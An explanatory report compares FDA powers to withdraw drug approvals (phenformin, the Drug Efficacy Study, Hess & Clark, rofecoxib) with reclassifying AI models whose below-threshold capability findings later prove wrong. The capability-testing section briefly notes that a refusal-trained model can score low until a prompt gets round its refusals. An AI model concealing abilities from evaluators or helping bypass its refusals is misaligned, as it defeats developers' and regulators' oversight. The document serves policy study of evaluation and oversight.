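# Drug approval withdrawal as a precedent for reclassifying AI models

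## What do a drug approval and an AI capability finding have in common?

Withdrawing a drug approval ends a company's permission to sell a medicine in the United States, either altogether or for one use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may market, can order a withdrawal. The company that holds the approval, known as the sponsor, can also request one. Some withdrawals follow new evidence that the drug is more dangerous than its trials suggested or that it does not work.

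The most advanced AI models raise a similar problem. Company policies, and now some laws, attach extra duties to a model once it reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Developers test their models against the threshold, but a test can be wrong, and a later, better one may show that a model its developer had judged to be below the threshold was above it all along. Someone then has to reclassify the model, that is, change its regulatory status to reflect the new evidence.

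A drug approval gives the sponsor the permission it needs to sell the drug. A below-threshold finding (the conclusion, based on tests, that a model has not reached a threshold) usually grants no permission but spares the developer duties that would otherwise apply. Withdrawing an approval therefore removes a right, while overturning a below-threshold finding adds obligations to a product that people may already be using.

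Scholars and advocates have proposed FDA-style oversight of advanced AI since about 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, made the case again in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. The question here is what happens after a decision proves wrong, not whether governments should build such a system.

### How a drug reaches the market

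A drug's sponsor, rather than the FDA, normally tests the drug, first in the laboratory and in animals and then in people. The agency reviews the results. Human trials run in three phases, which typically involve 20 to 80 people in phase 1, hundreds in phase 2 and thousands in phase 3, according to an FDA infographic. Phase 3 trials gather more evidence on safety and effectiveness across different doses and groups of patients.

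The sponsor then files a new drug application, which must include reports on every study, including unfavorable ones, and the proposed labeling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers mainly consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the labeling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods are adequate. In *Step 4*, a guide for patients, the FDA says that a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, while a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision, normally within 6 to 10 months of a complete application, and the agency can consult a committee of outside experts when the data leave questions unanswered.

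Every drug has risks, so officials ask whether its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the people meant to take it. The answer depends on the disease. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains that reviewers may accept risks in a drug for a life-threatening illness with no other treatment that they would reject for a milder condition. Each approval therefore covers a particular indication, meaning a disease and a patient group, and one drug can have several indications. The label, which is the FDA-approved prescribing information, describes the indication, the benefits, the risks and how doctors should manage those risks. The sponsor may advertise the drug only for its approved indications.

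*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this arrangement approval regulation. A government licence depends at least partly on the results of a required minimum of experiments.

### Why approval rests on limited evidence

An approval can be wrong because the drug does not work or because it causes harm that nobody saw in the trials. The statistics of the two cases are quite different.

Federal law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which the FDA long read as two adequate and well-controlled trials. The second trial makes it less likely that an ineffective drug will succeed by chance. By the usual statistical convention, a single trial of a substance that does nothing will still favour it about 2.5% of the time, or 250 times in 10,000. If the substance must succeed in two independent trials, the probability falls to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.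 Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, go through this arithmetic in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* and then argue that the agency should stop relying on it. They say a second trial guards only against chance, not against a weak comparison treatment or a badly chosen measure of success, and two trials can share such a flaw. They also concede that, under the two-trial default, the FDA approved "numerous products" that later proved unsafe or ineffective.

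The FDA's formal position on how many trials an approval needs is not fully settled. Congress provided in 1997 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence could meet the standard for effectiveness. The agency's notice for *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026) explains how sponsors can take that route, but the document is a draft and isn't binding. In July 2026 the acting commissioner backed away from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journals, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. For some serious diseases, the FDA also accepts an early measure that stands in for benefit, provided the sponsor runs further trials once the drug is on sale.

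Safety is harder to establish because reviewers are trying to show an absence of harm. The National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) states that at approval, knowledge of a drug's effectiveness is limited and far less is known about its risks. Trials before approval often enrol only a few hundred or a few thousand people over a fairly short time. The report gives the example of a second-generation rotavirus vaccine. Its trials were large by ordinary standards, but only monitoring after licensing detected that it raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. There was about 1 extra case in every 51,000 to 68,000 vaccinated infants.

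If a harm strikes 1 person in 51,000, a trial that gives the product to 3,000 people has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/51,000)^3,000, or about 6%, of including even one case. The sponsor would need to treat roughly 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since intussusception also occurs in infants who never had the vaccine.

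Trial size is only part of the problem. Some harms take years to appear, and critics complain that trial sites pick patients who do not resemble the people who will eventually take the drug. The National Academies committee concluded that substantial uncertainty about a drug's benefits and risks remains until a large and diverse population has used it over time. In *Step 5* of its guide for patients, the FDA describes complete safety information at the time of approval as "impossible".

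Safety problems are often discovered after a drug is approved, but they seldom end the approval. One study of such problems counted 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals, according to a summary by the Alliance for Patient Access. The group advocates fast access to new drugs, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The general pattern agrees with the FDA's own account, in which new risks usually lead to a change in the label.

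### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

AI developers began publishing policies built around capability thresholds in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies use such thresholds. The dangers the policies mention most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

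The thresholds are mostly described in words. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. The "Critical" level covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards from the development stage.

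Thresholds also appear in regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish how they define thresholds and how they assess whether a model has crossed them. In both cases, the developer does much of the defining and assessing.

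To test a model against a threshold such as OpenAI's, evaluators look for evidence that the model does or doesn't meet it. They can compare its answers to expert-level questions with those of specialists, have it attempt part of the dangerous work by itself, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a relevant task. METR's account of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes uplift trials, tests of how far the model could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

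Many developers begin with a simple screening test and test further only if the result is worrying. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, goes further by presuming that its own model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found definitively below it. If the finding about the outside model is wrong, the presumption about G42's model loses its support.

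A below-threshold finding is a false negative if the model had the ability but the test did not detect it. A false positive is the opposite error, in which the developer treats a model as dangerous when it is not. False negatives are always a risk because a test records only what a model did with the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers gave it. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it is never complete. For instance, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly until someone finds a prompt that gets round the refusals. In its framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

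Suppose for simplicity that ability is a single number. Let *T* be the threshold, *m* the ability that the test measured, and *c* the model's ability with better elicitation. The elicitation gap is *g* = *c* − *m*. The developer reports a below-threshold finding when *m* < *T*, but the finding is a false negative if the margin *T* − *m* is no larger than *g*. The test that produced *m* does not reveal *g*, so the developer has to estimate the gap in some other way or leave a generous margin. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR quotes, took the second approach and required a model to fall "sufficiently far below" the thresholds.

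The gap also grows as users find better prompts and engineers build better tools around the same model. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, and later studies mostly reveal what it was doing from the start. A model that was in practice below a threshold when its developer tested it may cross that threshold a year later without being changed.

### The two decisions side by side

| | Drug approval | Below-threshold finding |
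|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The sponsor, in trials whose data and sites the FDA can inspect | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who decides | The FDA | Usually the developer, under its own policy |
| What the decision permits | Sale of the drug for a stated indication | Release or further development without the safeguards that the threshold would trigger |
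| What can emerge later | Rare or slow harms, or a lack of benefit | Abilities that earlier tests did not draw out |
| Who suffers if the decision is too lenient | Patients who take the drug | Possibly anyone, including people who never used the model |
| Who suffers if the decision is too strict | Patients who go without a useful drug, and the sponsor | The developer, which pays for needless safeguards, and users who lose access |

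The difference in the second row is in who reviews the evidence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that other high-stakes industries do not let companies evaluate their own risks, and cites the clinical trials that the FDA requires of drug companies. But drug companies run those trials themselves, and the FDA then reviews them with access to all the data and the power to refuse approval. An AI developer that makes a below-threshold finding often has no such reviewer, although outside groups do test some models.

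The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also mislead, because the dangerous error has a different name in each field. Drug trials test for benefit, so a false positive lets a useless drug through, whereas capability tests check for danger, so a false negative lets a dangerous model through. Weak evidence therefore counts against a drug sponsor but in favour of an AI developer. A small, sloppy effectiveness trial will probably fail to show a benefit, which keeps the drug off the market, while a small, sloppy capability test will probably fail to find the ability, which lets the model escape the extra duties.

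A finding about an AI model's capabilities is more like a finding about a drug's safety than one about its benefits. Reviewers who find no sign of a rare harm in 3,000 patients are in much the same position as evaluators who find no sign of a dangerous ability after a few weeks of testing. Neither group has shown that the harm or ability is absent, and the value of their results depends on how thoroughly they looked. The parallel is looser when a drug loses its approval because a promised benefit never appeared, since the sponsor had claimed something positive and failed to prove it.

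In the United States, the difference between granting permission and sparing developers duties may also be narrowing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, argues that the programme works in practice as compulsory licensing. According to the essay, the administration had already revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, while nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. This is one commentator's reading of a few weeks of events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to grant this kind of power explicitly. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes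 him as saying that the release of a model that fails mandatory safety tests should be "blocked or reversed", and reports that he uses aviation regulation as his template. A power to reverse a release would be the closest AI equivalent to withdrawing a drug approval.

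## What can the FDA do when new evidence undermines an approval?

When new evidence undermines an approval, the FDA can take seven measures, which range in severity from a public warning to an emergency suspension. Withdrawing the approval is among the most severe. Most of the powers come from section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. Congress added the powers over labels, studies and distribution in 2007, after the scandal over the painkiller rofecoxib. Formally, the powers belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA and has delegated nearly all of them to it.

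| Measure | Provision | Trigger | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety communication | § 355(r) | None stated | None |
| Ordered label change | § 355(o)(4) | New information on safety or reduced effectiveness that belongs on the label | Up to about 90 days from notice to revised label, without an appeal or extension |
| Required study or trial | § 355(o)(3) | New safety information, if the drug is already approved | A timetable for each study |
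| Restricted distribution and other risk programmes (REMS) | § 355-1 | New safety information, and a decision that the benefits outweigh the risks only with a programme | 120 days for the sponsor's proposal, then normally 180 days for the FDA's decision |
| Request for voluntary withdrawal | 21 CFR 314.150(d), a regulation | A potential problem serious enough to take the drug off the market | None |
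| Formal withdrawal | § 355(e) | A finding on one of the statutory grounds | Notice and the chance of a hearing first, with no limit on the length; 60 days to appeal |
| Emergency suspension | § 355(e), proviso | An imminent hazard to public health | Immediate, with an expedited hearing afterwards |

### Warnings, studies and restrictions

A safety communication tells doctors and patients about a risk but does not change the approval. The FDA must keep a public website with its latest safety information and alerts, along with recalls and warning letters. Section 355(r) sets no standard of evidence for an alert, so the agency can publish one while it is still working out how serious the risk is.

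A label change takes longer because the sponsor can contest it. When the FDA learns of something that belongs on the label, it notifies the sponsor, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should not change. If the two disagree, they normally have up to 30 more days to discuss it. The FDA then has 15 days to order a change, after which the sponsor has 15 days to submit the new label or 5 days to appeal within the agency. The FDA can shorten all of these periods to protect public health.

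A sponsor that ignores an FDA order to change a drug's warnings cannot legally ship the drug across state lines. In principle, a dispute over warnings can therefore take a drug off the market while its approval still stands.

The FDA can use the same penalty to enforce its power to require studies. It can make a sponsor investigate a known serious risk, a signal of one, or a risk that the available data only suggest. If the drug is already on sale, the FDA needs new safety information first. It can require a study only if it concludes that side-effect reports and its own monitoring system will not provide the information it needs, and a clinical trial only if it concludes that a study will not. The sponsor submits a timetable and reports on its progress. Missing the timetable is a violation unless the FDA decides that the sponsor had good cause.

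Required studies are very common. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* examined 110 products that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 and found that 97 (88%) had at least one such requirement at approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the 2007 law is one of four authorities under which the agency issues these requirements. Most of them reflect gaps that reviewers already knew about when they approved the drug.

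When a drug is too dangerous to sell like other medicines but too useful to remove, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. The milder versions consist of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The stricter ones can require that only specially certified doctors prescribe the drug, that only hospitals dispense it, that patients have a laboratory test first, or that every patient join a registry.

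The FDA may impose these stricter limits only on an effective drug that it would otherwise reject or withdraw, so restricted distribution is legally a substitute for withdrawal. The agency must also avoid unduly burdening patients' access, particularly for those who have life-threatening diseases or live in rural areas. The sponsor must assess the programme's effectiveness after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. According to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, the scheme took effect in March 2008, and 74 drugs had an active REMS in September 2018.

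The "new safety information" that triggers a REMS can be a new analysis of existing data, so the FDA does not have to wait for another trial or another death.

### Withdrawal by agreement or by order

If the FDA considers a potential problem with a drug serious enough to remove it from the market, it can tell the sponsor so and ask it to give up its right to a hearing. *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. If the sponsor agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval without having to prove its case or make a formal finding against the drug. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a short summary of both sides' reasons.

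A sponsor that opposes withdrawal, as in the dispute over Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, can insist on the formal procedure. The FDA notifies the sponsor and offers it a hearing, and may also notify companies that make identical or similar products. The sponsor replies with its reasons and data, and the commissioner decides whether they justify a hearing. After the hearing, or after lawfully refusing one, the agency can issue a withdrawal order, which must state its findings.

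The sponsor has 60 days to appeal a withdrawal order to a federal court of appeals. The order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it, and the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if the record reasonably supports them. Until the FDA issues the order, the approval stands and the sponsor can keep selling the drug. The statute sets no deadline for issuing it. Troutman Pepper's *Accelerated Approval Process Is Not Without Risk* (2024) describes a separate, faster procedure that Congress has since created for drugs with accelerated approval.

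AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds a "significant drop" in the agency's ability to act, and in its record of acting successfully, once a drug is on the market. Before approval, delay costs the company money because it cannot sell the drug until the FDA agrees. In a formal withdrawal, the agency has wide legal powers, but delay benefits the company because the drug stays on sale during the dispute.

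### The emergency power and phenformin

Under Section 355(e), if the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", he or she can suspend an approval immediately and offer the sponsor an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the head of the FDA. A suspension also covers generic copies of the drug, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*.

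Nobody had used the suspension power before 1977. Phenformin was a pill for adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. Judge Corcoran's 1977 ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, gives the chronology. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing the drug, and in January 1977 its label changed. On 22 April a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the Secretary to suspend the drug. The FDA began an ordinary withdrawal on 6 May, with hearings due to start on 5 October.

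The Secretary did not wait for them. On 25 July, 94 days after the petition, he suspended the approvals and ordered general marketing to end within 90 days.

He relied on estimates from the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, which expected phenformin to kill between 4 and 60 patients a month. The bureau thought an ordinary withdrawal could take 6 to 12 months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. The low end looks understated, since 4 deaths a month would make 24 in six months. The ranges are wide because nobody knew how common the condition was among users, and estimates ran from 0.25 to 4 cases per 1,000 users a year. By the bureau's monthly figures, between 12 and 180 people could have died even during the 90-day wind-down if patients had kept taking the drug at the same rate.

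The Secretary applied five criteria:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course;
2. how likely that harm was;
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug suddenly;
4. the likelihood that the ordinary procedure would end in withdrawal anyway;
5. whether anything else would protect the public.

Two of the five factors concern the danger relative to how long the normal withdrawal process takes. A slower process makes an emergency easier to justify, and a regulator that could finish a withdrawal in three weeks would seldom need the emergency power.

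Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep phenformin available. They argued that the hazard could not be imminent because the FDA had held much of the data for a long time. Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis, and that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary withdrawal procedure was enough. He accepted that respectable scientists disagreed about the drug, but said this did not make the Secretary's decision arbitrary. The age of the data did not matter either, because the FDA said it had understood the size of the risk only after re-examining them. He also approved the 90-day delay and a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, though the plaintiffs objected that the statute mentioned neither.

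### What each ground requires

Section 355(e) lists five grounds on which the FDA must withdraw an approval. One is failure to file required patent information. The other four concern the drug or the truthfulness of its application, and they differ in how much the FDA has to show.

The most demanding ground for withdrawing approval is that the drug is unsafe. The FDA needs clinical experience, tests or other scientific data that show it is dangerous when doctors use it as approved. The data don't have to be new.

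The agency can instead find that the drug is "not shown to be safe". This requires new evidence, such as clinical experience that the agency lacked at approval or results from new test methods. Results from an older method also count if the method did not seem reasonably applicable at the time of approval. The agency weighs the new evidence together with the old and asks whether the drug is still shown to be safe. It doesn't have to show that the drug harms people. A better laboratory test may therefore reopen the question for a drug that has not changed. This is the closest parallel in drug law to a below-threshold finding that no longer holds once someone tests the same AI model more thoroughly.

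The standard for effectiveness is similar. To withdraw approval, the FDA must find that new information, considered with the original evidence, shows there is no longer substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug does what its label claims. The agency does not have to prove that the drug is ineffective. If the supporting trials turn out to be unsound and no others replace them, the approval no longer has a basis, even if many doctors believe the drug works.

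The FDA can withdraw an approval if it shows that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The statute's text does not require proof that the sponsor lied on purpose, or that the drug is dangerous or ineffective. Congress wrote a narrower rule for generic drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to withdraw approval of abbreviated drug applications* (2023), the FDA must find that bribery, fraud or a material false statement helped the company obtain or speed up the approval.

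The agency may, but doesn't have to, withdraw an approval on some other grounds, including missing records and a sponsor's failure to correct poor manufacturing or a misleading label within a reasonable time. The regulations also allow withdrawal if a sponsor doesn't explain why it left out a report of one of its own studies.

The FDA's duty to withdraw an approval is also weaker than the word "must" suggests. It applies only after the agency has made one of these findings, and the agency can make a finding only after giving notice and the chance of a hearing. The statute sets no deadline for starting this process.

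### The Drug Efficacy Study

The FDA once had to re-examine thousands of approvals together after Congress raised the standard. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show only that a new drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected. In 1962 Congress also required evidence of effectiveness, including for drugs already on sale. Sponsors had two years to produce it. Some older drugs that had never needed an application were exempt.

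The FDA had let 9,457 drug applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of the drugs were still on the market. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to review those drugs. Expert panels, each covering a class of drugs, judged the evidence for about 16,500 claims, or roughly four per drug. Sponsors could send the panels their best data. These figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973).

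The panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs, about 11%, proved effective for everything their makers claimed. The panels judged each claim separately, so a drug could fail on three uses and pass on a fourth.

The panels only advised the FDA, which then had to act on each product. In January 1968 the agency announced that it would also apply their conclusions to copycat drugs. Companies had launched thousands of these without applications of their own, and by one estimate there were five identical or similar drugs for every drug with an effective application. In 1969 the FDA issued rules on what counted as an adequate and well-controlled study. A court blocked the rules because the agency hadn't given proper notice, and the agency reissued them in May 1970. It was still publishing follow-up notices on individual products in July 1972, including one in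 the Federal Register (1972) for the antibiotic colistin sulfate.

Lutrexin, the drug in the Supreme Court case, shows how long a manufacturer could contest the withdrawal of an approval. Its maker, Hynson, recommended it for premature labour, miscarriage and menstrual pain. The FDA had warned Hynson that its studies were not well controlled, but the old law did not allow the agency to refuse the application for that reason, and it took effect in 1953. When a panel later reviewed the drug, Hynson submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel rejected the claims as inappropriate or unwarranted without better documentation, and the FDA eventually withdrew the approval without a hearing. In June 1973, more than ten years after Congress had changed the standard, the Supreme Court decided that Hynson should have had a hearing.

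A manufacturer could also keep its drug out of a withdrawal by requesting a hearing. *DESI NDA withdrawal*, an undated trade report from the Pink Sheet, describes an FDA decision to end approvals for certain heart drugs that lacked evidence of effectiveness against angina. The decision excluded nine products whose makers had requested hearings.

### Who has to prove what

The FDA had thousands of doubtful claims to review and could not have held a full hearing on every one. So it adopted a procedure like a court's summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because there is no real dispute about the facts. A sponsor that wanted a hearing had to submit its reasons and a full analysis of its data. If the submission contained no adequate and well-controlled study, the commissioner could refuse the hearing and withdraw the approval.

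The Supreme Court upheld this procedure. It held that the sponsor in an effectiveness case has the burden of showing that substantial evidence exists, and that neither the statute nor the Constitution requires a hearing when the sponsor's own papers show that it cannot win. The justices also wrote that if the agency had to hold a hearing for every product the panels had questioned, it could never remove the drugs that failed the standard. For the same reason, they let the FDA deal with a drug and its copies in one proceeding, as long as every manufacturer had a chance to be heard.

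However, the FDA can refuse a hearing only when the sponsor's evidence breaks a precise rule. The Court gave two examples from the regulations. One rule required a study to include a summary of its methods of analysis, which a reader can easily check. Another required "adequate assurance" that the patients were suitable subjects, which is a matter of judgment. A study that may have broken a rule requiring judgment usually deserves a hearing. If a sponsor appeals a refusal, the reviewing court checks whether the commissioner described the study accurately and whether its flaws are conclusive under the rules. A majority of the justices thought Hynson's submission was good enough for a hearing.

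Justice Powell agreed with that result but thought the FDA's strict requirements for granting a hearing might deny sponsors the one Congress had promised, particularly for a drug that doctors had used for two decades and qualified experts supported. He was the only justice to write this, but his concern is serious because a regulator that both writes the rules of evidence and decides who has met them can shut out a sponsor with a reasonable case.

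An appeals court reviewed the 1969 rules when the drug company Upjohn challenged an order denying it a hearing. The Supreme Court later cited that decision among those that had upheld the rules.

In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that before any burden passes to the sponsor, the FDA must present a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify withdrawal if nobody answered it. The notice to the sponsor must include the facts the agency relies on. A vague notice may be enough to schedule a hearing, but not to deny one. In an earlier case, the same court threw out an FDA withdrawal because the notice was "cryptic and conclusory".

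Hess & Clark also concerned a safety question that arose from better tests. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that helps cattle gain weight on less feed, but it causes cancer. Congress nevertheless allowed farmers to use it as long as an approved test found no trace of it in the meat, and the approved mouse test found none. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture tried a more sensitive chemical method and detected small amounts in beef liver. The FDA withdrew DES feed in August 1972 but left implants, small pellets in the animal's ear, on the market while the department studied them. A test with a radioactive tracer then detected residues 120 days after implantation. On 27 April 1973 the FDA withdrew the implants without a hearing, even though its order stated that it had no reason to believe the implants had endangered public health.

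The court set the order aside, partly because the makers had never had a chance to examine or answer the tracer results. The agency also had not formally approved the new test, so it could not use the strict rule against any residue and had to establish that the implants were "not shown to be safe". The judges said that detecting a trace was not enough to establish this. The FDA had not properly investigated whether the residues were harmful or weighed the possible risk against the benefits for meat production, so it could not yet demand that the makers prove their product safe. Sales of the implants could continue while the agency started again.

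The case involved an animal drug, and the judges cautioned that safety and effectiveness cases need not follow the same course. But the sequence for human drugs is broadly the same. The FDA discloses evidence that raises a serious doubt, the sponsor then has to show that the drug still meets the standard, and a hearing follows if the reply creates a genuine dispute of fact. The FDA's first step is easier in effectiveness cases because its published rules already specify exactly what evidence the sponsor must bring, whereas no similar rules existed for showing that a trace of DES was safe.

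### How often safety actions follow approval

The best-known count of safety events after approval is *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017). It covers the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It follows them until February 2017, when the typical product had been on the market for 11.7 years, and counts withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications.

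About 71 of the products (32%) had at least one safety event. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 events in total, with the same breakdown that the Alliance for Patient Access gave. Only 3 of the events were withdrawals, affecting about 1.4% of the products. Withdrawals may be rare because warnings usually deal with the problem, or because the FDA finds withdrawal too slow and costly to attempt, and the count doesn't show which. The count also leaves out drugs that lost their approval for lack of benefit.

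Events were more frequent among biologics, psychiatric drugs, products with accelerated approval, and products the agency approved near its deadline for a decision. Short reviews do not in themselves seem to explain the higher frequency near the deadline, since products with a total review time under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, though reviewers in a hurry might still make more mistakes.

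A newer count is higher, partly because it includes more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, and half of those had their first within 2.2 years. But 33 of the drugs had new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only 6 received a new boxed warning, 4 were the subject of a safety communication, and 2 left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had any of these three actions.

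*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that earlier study came within seven years of a drug's launch.

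## What do rofecoxib and rosiglitazone show about early warnings?

Rofecoxib, a painkiller, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, both reached the American market in 1999, and researchers later suspected both of causing heart attacks. Merck kept selling rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, for almost four years after a large trial gave the first strong warning. It stopped when another trial confirmed the danger. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, because of a similar warning, then lifted the restrictions when further evidence did not confirm the risk.

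### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach lining and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and has little effect on COX-1, so Merck hoped it would relieve arthritis without the bleeding. Sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and doctors prescribed the drug to more than 80 million patients in total (Kravitz 2006, *Author's Reply*).

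Merck tested the idea in a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The trial paper, published in November 2000, gave only these percentages, which corresponded to 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

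VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, and the VIGOR paper presented the result entirely as a benefit of naproxen. But rofecoxib could also plausibly do harm, because it reduces the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots. Researchers had known about this effect since the mid-1990s.

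The size of the difference counted against the naproxen explanation. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of the heart attacks its users would otherwise have had (1 − 4/17 = 76%). *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2004) later pooled 11 observational studies and found only 14% fewer heart attacks among naproxen users. A 14% reduction would make a harmless drug look about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen (1/0.86), but the ratio in VIGOR was above 4. However, ten of those studies appeared in 2002 or later, so the FDA could not have used them when it first saw the VIGOR results.

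The FDA moved slowly. Its advisory committee first discussed the heart risk almost two years after approval. In February 2001 its staff prepared two reports on the risk, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Outside scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety trials, but it asked Merck only to add precautions to the label. It could not then order new wording for a drug already on sale, so it had to negotiate. The new label appeared in April 2002, 17 months after the VIGOR paper. Under the timetable Congress set in 2007, the same change should take about 90 days if the company doesn't appeal.

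### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, APPROVe, in which 2,586 people who had previously had polyps took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for up to three years. Nobody in the comparison group was taking naproxen, so naproxen could not explain a difference in cardiovascular events.

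In the rofecoxib group, 46 patients had a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or a stroke, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one person followed for one year. The risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. Ten patients died in each group. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug worldwide without an FDA order.

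Merck designed APPROVe to study polyps, and nobody had run a large placebo-controlled trial mainly to find out whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. Topol (2004) therefore had some grounds to complain, in *Failing the Public Health*, that the danger came to light "only by happenstance". The complaint is still a little unfair, because APPROVe's plan included an assessment of heart safety, and a committee of outside experts judged each event without knowing which treatment the patient took.

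Merck emphasised that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. This claim mattered because most patients take a painkiller for much less time. But it came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned, and the first 18 months contained too few events to rule out an early difference. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months and 2.17 in trials of six months or more. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, later reported that Merck's own most recent analysis also pointed to an early risk.

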